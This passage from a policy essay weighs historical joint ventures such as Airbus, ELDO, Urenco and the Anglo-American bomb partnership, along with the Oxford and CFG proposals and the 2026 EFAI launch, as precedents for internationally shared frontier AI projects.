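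Inviting China to join the US-led project might not prevent a rival one. CERN turned down the Soviet approach, but Intelsat was open to the Soviet Union, which stayed out anyway. Forethought's design for an AGI project would make China an offer similar to Intelsat's, in which China could buy shares but would have no veto. An offer that gave China more influence would be more attractive to Beijing but much harder for Washington to accept.

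China is a partial counterexample. It joined Intelsat in 1977, despite the American role there, because it needed links to the rest of the world that Intersputnik could not provide. Countries would have less reason of this kind to join an AGI project, because an AI system can be useful within one country without connecting it to others. China also has a far larger market for AI than the Soviet bloc had for international calls, so a Chinese-led project need not stay small the way Intersputnik did.

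Intelsat and Intersputnik could operate side by side, and a better Soviet telephone link did not make the United States less safe. A rival AGI project might threaten the other side's security if the first side to succeed gained a lasting military advantage. Exchanges like those between CERN and Dubna would also be riskier between AGI projects, because visiting researchers could learn the methods that each side most wanted to protect.

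## Can middle powers build frontier AI together, as Europe built Airbus?

Airbus is the only one of the four ventures that set out to take customers from companies far ahead of it. This makes it the natural precedent for middle powers such as France, Germany, Canada and Japan, which have money and good researchers but no company at the frontier of AI.

### How Airbus caught up

In the 1960s, American companies built most of the airliners flying outside the Soviet bloc. European manufacturers designed good aircraft but sold too few of each to recover their costs. France built fewer than 300 of the Caravelle, one of the more successful European jets, while Boeing built more than 1,800 of its 727.

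In September 1967 the French, British and West German governments agreed to develop the A300, a wide-bodied airliner for short routes. Britain withdrew in April 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell. The following month, France and West Germany signed an agreement to continue and to split the cost equally. Hawker Siddeley, a British company, stayed on as a subcontractor to make the wings.

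Aérospatiale of France and Deutsche Airbus, a group of West German firms, founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970 with equal shares. It was a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a French legal form that lets companies run a joint project while remaining separate. CASA of Spain joined in 1971 with 4.2%, and British Aerospace took 20% in 1979. Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft and looked after customers, but the partners manufactured them in their own factories.

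Each country specialised. For the A300, France made the cockpit and part of the centre fuselage, West Germany made most of the rest of the fuselage, Britain made the wings, the Netherlands made the wings' moving parts, and Spain made the horizontal tail. The factories sent large, fully equipped sections to Toulouse for final assembly. General Electric, an American company, supplied the engines.

Governments financed new Airbus aircraft with loans, which the manufacturer repaid through a levy on each plane it delivered. A government could therefore profit if the aircraft sold well, but lost money if it did not. For the A300, these loans covered nearly all of the development cost.

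The A300 entered service in 1974, but Airbus sold almost none in 1976. It broke into the American market in 1977 by lending Eastern Air Lines four aircraft free for six months, and Eastern then ordered 23. The smaller A320, which entered service in 1988, became Airbus's best-seller. Airbus made its first operating profit in about 1990, about twenty years after its founding, and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

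The United States objected to the loans because they let Airbus take risks that Boeing's lenders would not have accepted. A 1992 agreement limited the loans to a third of a new aircraft's development cost. In 2004 the United States withdrew from the agreement and brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union responded with a case against American support for Boeing. Each side won in part. In 2019 the WTO authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 it authorised European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

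The consortium also gave its partners a reason to hide what their parts cost. Each partner was both an owner and a supplier, so it gained by charging Airbus more for its parts. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged, and in 2001 Airbus became a single company, with the British partner keeping 20% until 2006. National divisions outlasted the merger. In 2006 workers in Toulouse found that wiring from Hamburg did not fit the A380, partly because the two sites used different versions of the design software, and deliveries slipped by about two years.

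### What carries over to AI

Airbus did not need American consent because its founders neither asked the United States to share control, as allies would under Forethought's plan for AGI, nor tried to restrain it. They used American engines instead of building the whole aircraft from European parts, and a joint AI laboratory could likewise start with American chips.

The Arab News article and a 2025 paper from the Public AI Network both used "Airbus for AI" as their slogan. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites both Airbus and CERN as precedents and adapts a table from the Public AI Network's paper.

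Airbus had more time than an AI laboratory would. It built the A300 for more than thirty years, and governments could wait two decades for a profit because competing aircraft changed slowly. AI companies replace their best models every few months. Airbus also started with a twin-engine wide-body airliner, which its competitors did not sell. A late entrant in AI would need to find a similar gap in the market and fill it before a leading company did.

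Dividing the work would also be harder than it was for Airbus. Engineers can specify years ahead how a wing will join a fuselage, but the people training an AI model keep adjusting the data, software and design together, so they benefit from being in one team. Countries could still divide up some tasks, such as preparing data in their own languages, running data centres and testing finished models.

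### The Oxford blueprint

The Oxford blueprint of November 2025 has 29 authors, including Yoshua Bengio. They call their intended members "AI bridge powers", countries with significant talent, data and computing power that are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. They claim that these countries can produce frontier models together, and that they must do so to protect their sovereignty, economies and security.

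The second claim rests on a dilemma. If a country relies on American or Chinese AI, the supplier could cut off service, hold back its best models, copy sensitive data or raise prices. But avoiding foreign AI would weaken the country, because others will use it to pull ahead in industry, science and war.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers three alternatives to a joint project and rejects them all. Buying access to closed models leaves the supplier in control. Models with openly published weights are cheaper and safer to depend on, but they lag behind the frontier, and governments may, for security reasons, stop companies from publishing the most capable ones. A national champion would be expensive for each country and would probably stay behind the frontier.

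The argument that bridge powers can reach the frontier begins with costs. Running a model costs more as more people use it, so every country pays roughly for its own use. Training is a large fixed cost that does not depend on the number of users, and members can split it. The blueprint projects these costs for the leading projects:

| Year | Largest training run ($ billion) | Largest computing cluster ($ billion) |
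|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2026 | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| 2028 | 6.6 | 20.6 |

The projections are sensitive to the growth rates they assume, which are 2.4-fold a year for the cost of a training run and 1.9-fold for the cost of a cluster. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, says in *Frontier AI initiative* that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from the same $480 million in 2025, the largest run of 2028 would cost about $20.6 billion, three times the blueprint's figure. The table also leaves out the many experiments and failed attempts a developer needs for each model it releases.

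Known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had the computing power of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. According to the blueprint, new machines would narrow the gap. Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips, was already running, and five European "gigafactories" would each have more than 100,000 chips by 2027.

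That timetable now looks too optimistic. The European Union opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories only in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU was seeking €30 billion but only about €1 billion was committed. The blueprint had counted more than €20 billion in EU computing commitments.

The blueprint's main statistic on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who left those countries long ago for American companies. The statistic shows that bridge powers could try to bring many researchers home, but it gives little indication of how many would return.

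Members would also pool specialised data and share the cost of having experts label it. The blueprint suggests a few core sites instead of one in every country, so that enough good researchers work together. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licences in proportion. Appointed managers would run the project day to day, to avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back other multinational projects.

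The partnership could not outspend its rivals, so it would bet on new methods, especially for making AI reliable enough for hospitals, factories and governments. Reliable AI could be its equivalent of Airbus's twin-engined aircraft, a product that customers want and the leading companies do not offer, although those companies want the same customers.

The blueprint's best evidence that success depends on more than money is DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and Mistral, a French one. Both spent much less than the leading developers and produced somewhat worse but comparable models. They show that a developer can get close to the frontier on a modest budget, but not that it can keep up with the leaders, which the blueprint concedes would probably require much more investment.

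### The Centre for Future Generations plan

CFG proposed a more detailed European version in a 2024 report, published under its earlier name, the International Center for Future Generations. The plan included one central site for researchers and between one and five computing sites. The argument for spending €30–35 billion over three years was mostly about Europe's shortage of computing power. Europe's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, many of them old, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

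*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into an institutional design. Despite its title, it takes most of its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. An ARPA-style agency hires programme directors, gives each an ambitious problem and a large budget, and lets them fund whoever can help. Programmes end after five to seven years, and many fail.

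At CFG's laboratory, each new director would spend three months refining a plan and defending it before the leadership and outside experts. The programme would then join one of two tracks. On the first, the director would pay universities and companies across Europe to do the work. On the second, a permanent team would work together at the laboratory, often under tight security. The second track would include building large general-purpose models and research that could help attackers, such as some cybersecurity work.

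This arrangement would also give governments less reason to fight over the central site, because several countries could host research on the first track. ITER's members fought over its site. Airbus satisfied its governments by giving each a part of the aircraft to build. CFG would instead spread the less sensitive research across countries and keep the people building the largest models in one place.

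Membership would come in tiers. The founders would be states in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later but would have access only to less sensitive work. A board of member states would have the final say, and two independent expert boards would check the laboratory's research and its decisions to scale up and release models.

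Petropoulos and colleagues would publish the weights of early models so that small companies could build on them. The laboratory would license more dangerous models only to approved firms. It would keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers and sell access to them. Europe would therefore have open models while the risks were low and, once the risks were high, a publicly controlled supplier much like OpenAI or Anthropic.

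CFG recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body in which the Union can share funding and control with member states and companies. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for such bodies, and the EU already runs its supercomputers through one. CFG thinks this form would combine public accountability with the freedom to act like a start-up, but warns that the laboratory will fail if it has to follow the EU's usual rules on hiring and purchasing.

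### What seven governments launched

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit research laboratory that will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, among them the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the Lidl supermarkets. The governments also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time on public computers each year for five years.

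EFAI seems to have grown out of a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a "European Frontier AI Initiative", which CFG expected would launch in the first quarter of 2026. If so, it started at least eight months late. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

| | Oxford blueprint | CFG's laboratory | EFAI |
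|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Bridge powers in Europe and beyond | EU and EEA states, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Seven EU states, with the Commission |
| Money | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure | €30–35 billion over three years | More than €1 billion to start |
| Legal form | For the founders to decide | EU Joint Undertaking | European Digital Infrastructure Consortium |
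| Results | Licences for members, or open release | Open at first, then restricted as risks grow | Open science |
| Main aim | Models at or near the frontier | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | New research directions and start-ups |

Three or more EU states can ask the Commission to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which suits a small group that wants to start without waiting for the other members. Canada is not among EFAI's founders, but its researchers and start-ups have gained access to Jupiter and other EU-funded supercomputers, according to Loupia (2026), in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Loupia adds that Europe and Canada together still do not match the giant American data centres.

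EFAI's planned computing power is far below that of the largest AI data centre. Its 100 million chip-hours equal about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year, slightly less than half the number in Jupiter. If each chip used 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, together they would use about 23 megawatts. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, roughly 40 times as much. The United States has other sites of a similar kind.

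Another way to measure the allowance is by the model it could train. A chip like Jupiter's might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum. If EFAI spent a whole year's chip time on one model, the total would be:

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 14 times the 10²⁵ operations that the International Center for Future Generations gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but a seventh of the 10²⁷ at which Forethought's draft treaty would begin to restrict training. Newer chips could double or triple the total. But EFAI would need much of the computing time for experiments, so its largest model would use less than the total.

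The budget falls just as far short of what CFG wanted. If EFAI spends €1 billion over five years, and the chip time is extra and worth €2 an hour, it would have about €400 million a year, or 3–4% of the €10–12 billion a year in CFG's plan. The private money alone comes to €160 million a year, which would pay 400 people €400,000 each and leave nothing for other costs. Leading companies have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares.

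The founders do not present EFAI as a direct competitor to those companies. The Élysée says it will look beyond large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, and take on work that is too long-term for investors and too expensive for universities. This is closer to CERN than to Airbus, which repaid its loans from sales. A non-profit laboratory that publishes its results has little to sell, so it would struggle to repay loans the same way.

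### Is a laboratory that stays behind worth having?

The objection to all these plans is that the laboratory would remain one or more generations behind, so its members would pay for their own models and then want to use someone else's. The blueprint makes much of the same argument against staying behind the frontier and copying its advances. The leaders earn money that pays for their next models, the followers need constant subsidies, and businesses that use weaker AI become less efficient. If AI starts doing much of the research, the gap could widen further. These problems would also apply to a public laboratory that started behind and never caught up.

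The blueprint's two claims are therefore in tension. Countries most need their own frontier AI if progress is fast and the leaders keep their best systems to themselves, but a late entrant would also find it hardest to catch up under those conditions. If progress slowed, bridge powers could catch up more easily but would also risk less by relying on suppliers.

Supporters reply that the partnership could be useful even if its models trailed the best ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects it to strengthen members' negotiating position, improve their armed forces and make them less dependent on foreign systems. Even a weaker model can help in a negotiation because it limits what a supplier can threaten. A government that would have no AI if an American company cut it off might accept almost any terms. If it had its own model, a year behind the company's, being cut off would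 set it back only a year.

This is a good argument, but open models already provide the same insurance. Any government can download one and keep running it, whatever its maker does later. A European laboratory would add bargaining power only if its models were better than the open ones, if the open models' licences ruled out important uses, or if companies stopped publishing their weights. The blueprint predicts that governments will press companies to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous, which is plausible. The laboratory would then insure its members against a change that has not happened yet, and they would need to keep it close enough to the frontier for its models to be a useful substitute.

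A joint laboratory would also leave its members dependent on American chips, and the blueprint says that its plans assume continued access to them. This is still better than relying on American models, because a company can cut off access to a model immediately, while chips already in a European data centre will keep working for years. But a laboratory that could not buy the next generation of chips would soon fall further behind. Members' existing leverage through ASML probably gives them more influence over the American government than a second-rank model would.

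The case for open research is stronger at EFAI's size. A new method for making AI more reliable can be valuable even if it has been tested only on a fairly small model, and publishing it would help companies and universities that could never afford to do the work themselves. The laboratory could also train researchers who might otherwise leave Europe. Foreign companies could also use the published results, so open research does more for science and safety than for European sovereignty.

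The blueprint says the partnership would bring similar benefits even if it missed the frontier, including better datasets, returning talent and more capable governments. But it adds that only frontier-competitive models would make members less vulnerable to dependency and weakness. By that standard, EFAI is a worthwhile research programme but far too small to achieve what the blueprint wanted from a partnership.

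EFAI's founders could make it larger. A single gigafactory with 100,000 chips would have almost nine times the computing power EFAI expects, if it used the same type of chip. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the site would still be only about a fifth the size of Colossus 2, measured by power. EFAI would also have to persuade governments to give it the whole site while European companies were asking for time on the same machines.

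## Does citing the ventures that survived mislead?

Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus all lasted long enough to build something, which is largely why writers on AI know about them. European governments also set out to build a space rocket, a uranium enrichment plant and a fighter jet together, but proposals for a joint AI project seldom mention these efforts. Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from the cases that lasted and ignoring those that failed. How much it matters here depends on what a writer uses the precedents to argue.

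### What a success can prove

Intelsat is enough to show that governments *can* own a strategic technology together, however many other ventures failed. Forethought can fairly call it a "proof of concept" if it means only that such ownership is possible.

To show that such a venture is likely to succeed, we need a success rate, which means counting the failures too. We also need to examine the failures before saying that some feature causes success, because they may have had the same feature. Forethought comes close to making a causal claim when it recommends starting with a small group of allies, as Intelsat did.

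Suppose governments had attempted 30 joint ventures and 10 survived, 8 of them with small founding groups. A writer who looked only at the survivors would advise founders to keep the group small, but whether that is good advice depends on how many of the 20 failures also had small groups.

| Failures with small founding groups (invented) | Survival rate, small groups | Survival rate, large groups |
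|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| 16 of 20 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| 18 of 20 | 8 of 26 (31%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Every row has the same ten survivors. If 8 of the failures are small groups, small groups did much better than large ones, and if 18 are, they did worse. Group size makes no difference if small groups make up 80% of the failures, as they do of the survivors. Even a complete count would not show whether group size affected survival, since governments might choose small groups for the easier projects.

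### The European rocket

The failure most like Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus is probably ELDO, the European rocket organisation whose collapse left the Symphonie satellites without a European launcher. Its seven members divided the work on a three-stage rocket called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, the former missile Blue Streak. France built the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Belgium and the Netherlands handled guidance and radio links, and Australia provided the first launch site. The budget grew to almost four times the original estimate, and no Europa rocket ever put a satellite into orbit (Krige and Russo, *Reflections on Europe in Space*, 1994).

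Each government kept control of its own part, including contracts with its own companies, and ELDO's secretariat could do little more than check cost estimates. According to one eyewitness, the stages travelled separately to French Guiana for the 1971 launch, each with a national team that had written its own monitoring software. The rocket exploded soon after lift-off.

Edoardo Amaldi, who had helped found CERN, foresaw much of this in December 1961. He said it would be difficult to match three stages and a satellite from four countries, and he expected the rocket to be obsolete by the time it was ready. Krige and Russo show that the experts disagreed, so politicians did not simply ignore their advice. A German panel of scientists, engineers and industrialists unanimously recommended joining.

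They put more weight on the members' unequal starting points and on the military value of rockets. Britain had a first stage almost ready to fly, while West Germany was starting nearly from nothing. President de Gaulle wanted British know-how, and indirectly American know-how, for France's nuclear missiles. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, mainly wanted to show that Britain would make a good member of the Common Market. Each government kept its own contracts, which let it decide how much its partners learned but left nobody able to manage the whole project. A frontier AI project would start with the same problems, since one member would be far ahead and all would have secrets to protect.

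ELDO's sister body, the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), did better. It built scientific satellites and officially began in 1964, the same year as ELDO. Its members paid into a central fund, and its own managers placed the contracts. The members argued bitterly over who got the work, and Spain and Denmark threatened to leave, but after a shaky start ESRO put its satellites into orbit. It had ten members to ELDO's seven, so the larger of the two groups succeeded. Stronger management or a less sensitive subject may explain why. Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but stayed out of ELDO because they thought rockets would compromise their neutrality.

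### Partners who could buy elsewhere, or never came

Some ventures end before anyone builds anything. In July 1955 France suggested a uranium enrichment plant to West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, its partners in the talks that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs use. That November, experts from all six countries agreed that Europe urgently needed enriched uranium, according to Deschamps's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*. France estimated the cost at about 50 billion francs, and the plant would have taken five to seven years to bring into operation.

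The United States did not want Europe to become a nuclear power, and it made the planned European enrichment plant uneconomic. In February 1956 President Eisenhower offered the six countries 20 tonnes of enriched uranium. The American price was less than half what the European plant would probably charge, though Washington insisted on monitoring how buyers used the material. France's partners also worried that a European plant could supply bombs. By May 1957 only France wanted to start building at once.

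A foreign supplier could do the same to a middle-power AI laboratory. If American companies sold cheap access to their best models, perhaps with Washington's encouragement, the laboratory's members might stop paying for models of their own, since finance ministers would find it hard to justify the more expensive option. The members would then still have the dependence they had set out to avoid.

The United States chose the design and site of the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, before it looked for partners. In January 1991 the Department of Energy estimated the cost at $8.25 billion and wanted $1.7 billion of that from abroad, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to Super Collider*, an audit for Congress. By the end of September 1992 it had about $15 million, less than 1% of the goal, in pledges, labour and materials from India, Russia and China. Most of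 the rest would have had to come from Japan, which was still studying the project, according to LegiStorm's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider*. The department later told Congress it was confident of getting only $400 million (GAO 1992).

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993. By then auditors expected it to cost more than $11 billion in total (GAO, *Federal Research*), so a Japanese contribution might not have saved it. In March 1994 the Department of Energy estimated that closing the project would cost $568 million, and Texas wanted another $539 million back (GAO, *Federal Research*, 1994).

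The usual lesson is that countries are slow to pay for a machine that somebody else has already designed. An American AGI project would give allies the same reason to wait if it invited them only after choosing the developer and the sites. Forethought's plan at least avoids this problem, because the allies organise first and then bargain with Washington.

### Partners who wanted different things

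The Human Brain Project had money and partners but missed its best-known goal. The European Commission launched it in 2013 as a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, hoped to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. In July 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the project's narrow aims and its management, partly because its leaders had dropped much of the research on thought and behaviour from the core programme. After a mediator's report the following year, the project replaced its small executive committee and shifted towards shared tools.

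The Human Brain Project had spent about €600 million by the time it ended in September 2023. It had produced detailed brain atlases, software and a research platform that scientists still use, but no simulated human brain. A European AI laboratory could similarly produce good datasets and tools but no frontier model. Whether that counts as failure would depend on what its founders had promised.

Airbus was a partner in the most recent failure. In 2017 France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System, a programme worth about €100 billion for a fighter jet, accompanying drones and a secure network to link them. Spain joined later. Airbus represented Germany and Spain, and Dassault Aviation represented France. On 8 June 2026, after months of deadlock, France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter.

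The two companies had fought over who would control the work and over the aircraft's specifications, according to Rinke (2026), *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. The Jerusalem Post's article of the same title also lists access to intellectual property. The governments also wanted different aircraft. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and he questioned whether a new crewed fighter still made sense.

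A German official called the network the "actual core" of the programme and said it would continue after France and Germany abandoned their joint fighter, according to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). Within days, Airbus and seven other companies, six of them German, were forming a consortium to build a fighter without Dassault, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Sprenger (2026) reports in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that they needed new money quickly because the existing contracts were due to end in 2026.

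France and Germany had built the A300 airliner together despite many of the same industrial rivalries. Airlines in different countries wanted much the same airliner, but the French and German air forces did not want the same fighter. This comparison is more informative than a list of successes because the countries and the industry are similar but the results differ. It suggests that a joint AI project should find out early whether its members want the same system.

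These failures also show that following the advice to start small does not guarantee success. ELDO had seven members, the enrichment plant six and the fighter three, all fewer than CERN's twelve founders or Intelsat's nineteen. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this list, however, because it is as hand-picked as the list of favourites.

### How often do international organisations fail?

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018), the largest count of international organisations in general, covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. The count includes only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

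That figure makes failure look more common than it was. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also counts organisations as dead if they merged with another or were replaced by a successor. ELDO, for example, became part of the European Space Agency in 1975. Mergers and successions account for 101 of the 218 deaths. Excluding them, about 21% of the organisations died, and most of those dissolved formally or went ten years without visible activity.

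Of the organisations that ceased to exist, 22% did so within ten years of their founding and about half within twenty. An AI project would have to survive the same early years while its members were still arguing about money and control.

The risk also varied with the kind of work. Leaving aside mergers and successions, technical and scientific organisations such as CERN had slightly less than half the risk of economic ones at any given age (e^−0.754 ≈ 0.47, from the study's statistical model). Security organisations had about 1.8 times the risk of economic ones (e^0.581 ≈ 1.79). A frontier AI project would be a technical body with a large effect on its members' security, so it is hard to say which figure applies.

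Organisations with more members tended to last longer, but this may not count against starting small. The main analysis uses the number of members an organisation had at its death or in 2015, and successful bodies attract members over time. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives the same warning. The First World War allows a cleaner test because members can be counted before it began. Organisations that survived the war averaged 14 members in 1914, compared with 7 for those that did not. But there were only 47 organisations, and many of the small ones were European, so the war itself may explain much of the gap. Founders can also start small and add members later, as Intelsat did.

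Survival is a low standard, since an organisation can keep its offices open and achieve almost nothing. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organisations since 1950 by what they actually did:

| Category | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Meets at least once a year and makes some progress on its goals | About 52% |
| "Zombie" | Keeps operating fairly regularly but falls well short of its goals | Nearly 38% |
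| Dead | Never meets and shows no visible activity | About 10% |

Gray included only organisations that had at some point had a secretariat, a budget and permanent staff, which excluded mere trade treaties. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body founded in the late 1980s, went eighteen years without a full meeting before meeting again in 2012. In a more recent policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray replaces the "zombie" category with two, stagnation and change, because some organisations take up new work when their original purpose fades. The West African bloc ECOWAS, for example, did little for trade but became good at peacekeeping.

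Gray argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and let them make decisions. ELDO was not in the economic sample, but its failure fits this explanation well because its secretariat had so little authority. An AI project would find it harder than usual to attract staff, because it would have to hire from the same small group of people as companies that pay them millions.

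Supporters of a joint AI project can point out that governments would treat it as far more important than the average regional trade body. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations die much less often than minor ones, with only 21 deaths since 1815. Part of this difference could be survivorship bias again, since an organisation usually has to last some years before it becomes major.

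All these figures cover international organisations in general, most of which do not build large machines or train models. They would not include Airbus, which is a company, or the Human Brain Project. Counts of organisations also leave out those that governments discussed but never created, such as the enrichment plant. The figures do show that cooperation between governments often ends or carries on to little purpose, but they cannot give the odds for a CERN for AI.

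### What can be said for the precedents

Proponents can reasonably reply that a single case can be useful evidence of a feature's effects if the records show how that feature worked. Intelsat's case alone is enough to show that its founders moved faster because they kept the talks out of the UN and limited some deadlocks to sixty days. The records cannot show that the same choices would work for AI, but that objection applies to any historical comparison.

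A failed venture can also help later ones. France learned from ELDO how not to run a large project. It took the main responsibility for Ariane, and its national space agency used expertise it had gained on ELDO's Europa rocket. The European Space Agency let members choose most of the programmes they paid for, and on the most expensive ones the leading country paid most of the cost and managed the work. ELDO would have looked like a waste of money in 1973, but by 1995, after Ariane's commercial success, an observer could reasonably have called it a costly first attempt.

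This is a strong argument for trying if there is time to try again. Ariane first flew fifteen years after ELDO officially began, and Europe could use American rockets in the meantime, though with conditions. If the first group to develop AGI gained a lasting advantage, a failed joint project might not get a second attempt. The argument therefore supports shared computing or safety research better than it supports a single frontier project.

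Proponents can also make the same complaint about their critics' evidence. The Baruch Plan is a single case too, as Zaidi and Dafoe warned, so its failure is as weak a sample as Intelsat's success. The usual comparison is also unfair to the plan because writers judge it as a proposal, the stage at which most ambitious schemes fail, but judge the joint ventures only after governments had agreed to them. The enrichment plant is a fairer match, since it also failed in negotiations.

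### How the four did by their own aims

Ventures that survived did not necessarily succeed. Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus have very different records when measured against their founders' aims.

| Venture | Founders' main aim | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Build accelerators that no European country would pay for alone | It built both of the machines it planned, and the larger one started before its American rival | Achieved |
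| Airbus | Sell airliners in competition with American companies | It made an operating profit after about twenty years and overtook Boeing in deliveries after more than thirty | Achieved slowly, with government loans |
| Intelsat | Run a single worldwide satellite system | It covered the world about two years late, then lost its near-monopoly and became a private company | Partly achieved |
| ITER | Produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating systems put in | It has produced no fusion, and research should start in 2034 | Not yet achieved |

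ITER is alive by Gray's standard because its members meet and are building the reactor. The reactor has not yet been switched on, so it would be unfair to call ITER a failure, but it is odd to cite it as evidence that joint ventures deliver results. Supporters who cite it for bringing rivals together have a stronger case.

Intelsat's mixed rating matters most for AGI because Forethought wants its proposed project to be the only one training frontier models, and Intelsat was the only one of the four ventures that tried to be the sole provider in its field. Its near-monopoly lasted for a period that might be long enough for an AGI project, but American control of launches helped protect it, and Intelsat's own members eventually broke it.

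## Has any joint venture handled a technology of decisive military value?

Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus never had to decide who would control a decisive weapon. CERN's convention ruled out military work, Airbus was founded to build an airliner, and armed forces had their own satellites, separate from Intelsat's. The Pentagon worried about technologies related to a joint fusion reactor, but the reactor itself had little military use.

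Governments have tried several times to share something closer to a decisive weapon. The clearest cases are all nuclear.

| Arrangement | Members | What they meant to share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement (1943) | United States and Britain, with a Canadian on the committee | The wartime bomb project | It produced the bomb, and the United States then cut off its partners |
| Three-way agreement (1957) | France, Italy and West Germany | Military uses of atomic energy | France ended the nuclear part within about a year |
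| Multilateral Force (proposed in 1960) | NATO countries | Ships armed with American nuclear missiles | Governments never created it |
| Urenco (1970) | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany | Centrifuges for enriching uranium | It still operates, but a contractor's employee stole designs |
| AUKUS (2021) | Australia, Britain and the United States | Nuclear-powered submarines | Under way |

### The wartime bomb partnership

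Britain passed up the chance to join the United States in a bomb project while British work was ahead. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, and by September the government had accepted its advice to build one. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought their science was more advanced. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he did not want to be at the mercy of even a neighbour he trusted.

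A year later, Britain did not have the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. Now the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists in.

In the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with others unless both agreed. Churchill gave up any claim to post-war commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme and allocate scarce materials.

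Under the agreement, committee members and their immediate technical advisers would exchange all information, and scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully with each other. The committee would approve exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case, if they would help finish the bomb sooner. This limit hurt Britain after the war, because the large plants were in the United States.

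The British formally consented in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, but their influence soon faded. In a 1944 memorandum with Churchill, Roosevelt had promised that "full collaboration" would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it, but he told nobody in his government. After his death, American officials had no authenticated text and had to ask London for a copy, according to an editors' note to the memorandum.

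In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, asked for help with plants to make plutonium, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum, gives two of the American objections. Plants in Britain would be exposed to attack in a future war, and a private deal might compromise the UN talks on international control, where the Baruch Plan was negotiated.

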